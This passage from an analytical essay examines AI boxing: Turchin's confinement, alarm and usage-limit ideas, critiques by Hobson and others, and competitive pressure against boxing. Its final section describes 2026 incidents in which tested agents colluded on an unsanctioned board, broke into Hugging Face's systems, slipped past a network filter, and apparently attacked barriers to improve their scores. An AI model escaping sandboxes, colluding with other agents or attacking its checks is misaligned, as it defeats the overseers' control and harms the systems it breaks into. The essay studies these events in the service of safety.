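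Turchin wants the box to prevent an AI from becoming superintelligent, just as most of a nuclear reactor's defenses are meant to prevent a runaway chain reaction, because the outer walls offer much weaker protection once one has happened. While the AI is still near human level, it can improve itself only by methods that don't take superintelligence to invent and that its overseers wouldn't notice. Building a model of itself, for instance, would more than double its use of computing power, which a simple meter might reveal.

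The alarms are meant to catch the "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI decides to work against its owners. Turchin points out that an AI cannot hide its thoughts before deciding to, so the decision must be visible for a short time. That time might be only a millisecond, and he acknowledges that the internal processes of most neural networks are opaque. A visible thought is little use if nobody can find or understand it, so Hobson's doubts about reading an AI's simulations apply here too.

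Turchin also suggests limiting how often people use the AI. If each use has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* uses safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In his example, *p* is 1 in 10,000 and people ask 1,000 questions, which gives a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance falls to about 37% with 10,000 questions and close to zero with 100,000. Turchin accepts that confinement must eventually fail, but a few hundred answers might be enough to solve some very important problems.

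The formula assumes that every use carries the same risk. An AI might give 999 good answers to earn trust and cause harm with the last one, or spread a single plan across many answers. Limiting uses can also conflict with limiting bits. To save on uses, Turchin would ask the AI once for the code of a narrower AI that searches for life-extending drugs. But even a ten-kilobyte program contains about 80,000 bits, and people would presumably run it outside the box. The August 2022 team would have good reason to reject that request unless someone could verify the whole program.

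Turchin does not expect confinement to hold a superintelligence. As a rough illustration, he says people could run an AI with an IQ of 100 a billion times without risking a takeover, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. He admits that IQ does not really extend that far, and nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an EA Forum post about a RAND paper on security, argues that nobody should expect existing safeguards to stop a superintelligence by default, because human attackers have already beaten many of them. Reviewing and improving these safeguards could take years, and a rapid jump in AI capability might not leave enough time.

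### Projects without boxes

Even a perfect box contains only the AI that its owners put inside. Turchin calls boxing a local solution because other developers may neglect it or have bad intentions. He also lists high cost as a problem, because an expensive and complicated box makes the AI less useful. Hobson's comments suggest that competition would make this worse. He considers AIs that do separate, limited tasks useful and better than nothing until someone can build powerful agents, but he thinks it entirely possible that such agents will easily beat them. A company that had boxed its AI would then be under pressure to give it more freedom.

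*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* proposes that every organization capable of building AGI should adopt tested boxes and agree on a common level of escape risk, so that nobody gains by using a weaker box. The team admitted this agreement would be hard to reach. Hobson also doubts that people would notice a dangerous AI early and work together against it. He asked what was stopping someone from firing a missile at GPT-4's servers, and answered that OpenAI regarded the model as safe and useful and, as far as he knew, had not published the servers' locations. A developer who likewise trusts its own AI may see little need for a box.

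Competition can also be an argument for boxing. In *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* (2014), the LessWrong user Punoxysm imagined a project that planned to build a superhuman AI within three years and relied on ordinary computer security, because provably safe methods could not be ready in time. Punoxysm argued that technical or political pressure might force people to develop AI without the theoretical guarantees they would like. If that happens, refusing to work on boxes because they are imperfect would leave such a project with even less protection.

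### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

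OpenAI later disclosed another failure. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

These events are strong evidence that sandboxes in working laboratories can fail against present-day AI. They also make Hobson's advice to sandbox models from one another look sensible, though hard to carry out. In 2025 he had pointed out that it would be hard to train an AI researcher by trial and error without letting it run arbitrary code. A sandbox for such training has to withstand any program the AI writes, and the training may improve the AI's ability to write programs.

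The attack does not settle the argument about superintelligence. The agents had some route to the internet, which a sealed room would not give them, so their success is weak evidence about the strongest boxes. Even if the sandbox had held them, that would not have shown that it could hold something far more capable. The attack is more relevant to Turchin's hope of holding a human-level AI behind many independent barriers. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, so even an AI with no general goal of escaping may attack a barrier that keeps it from a better score.
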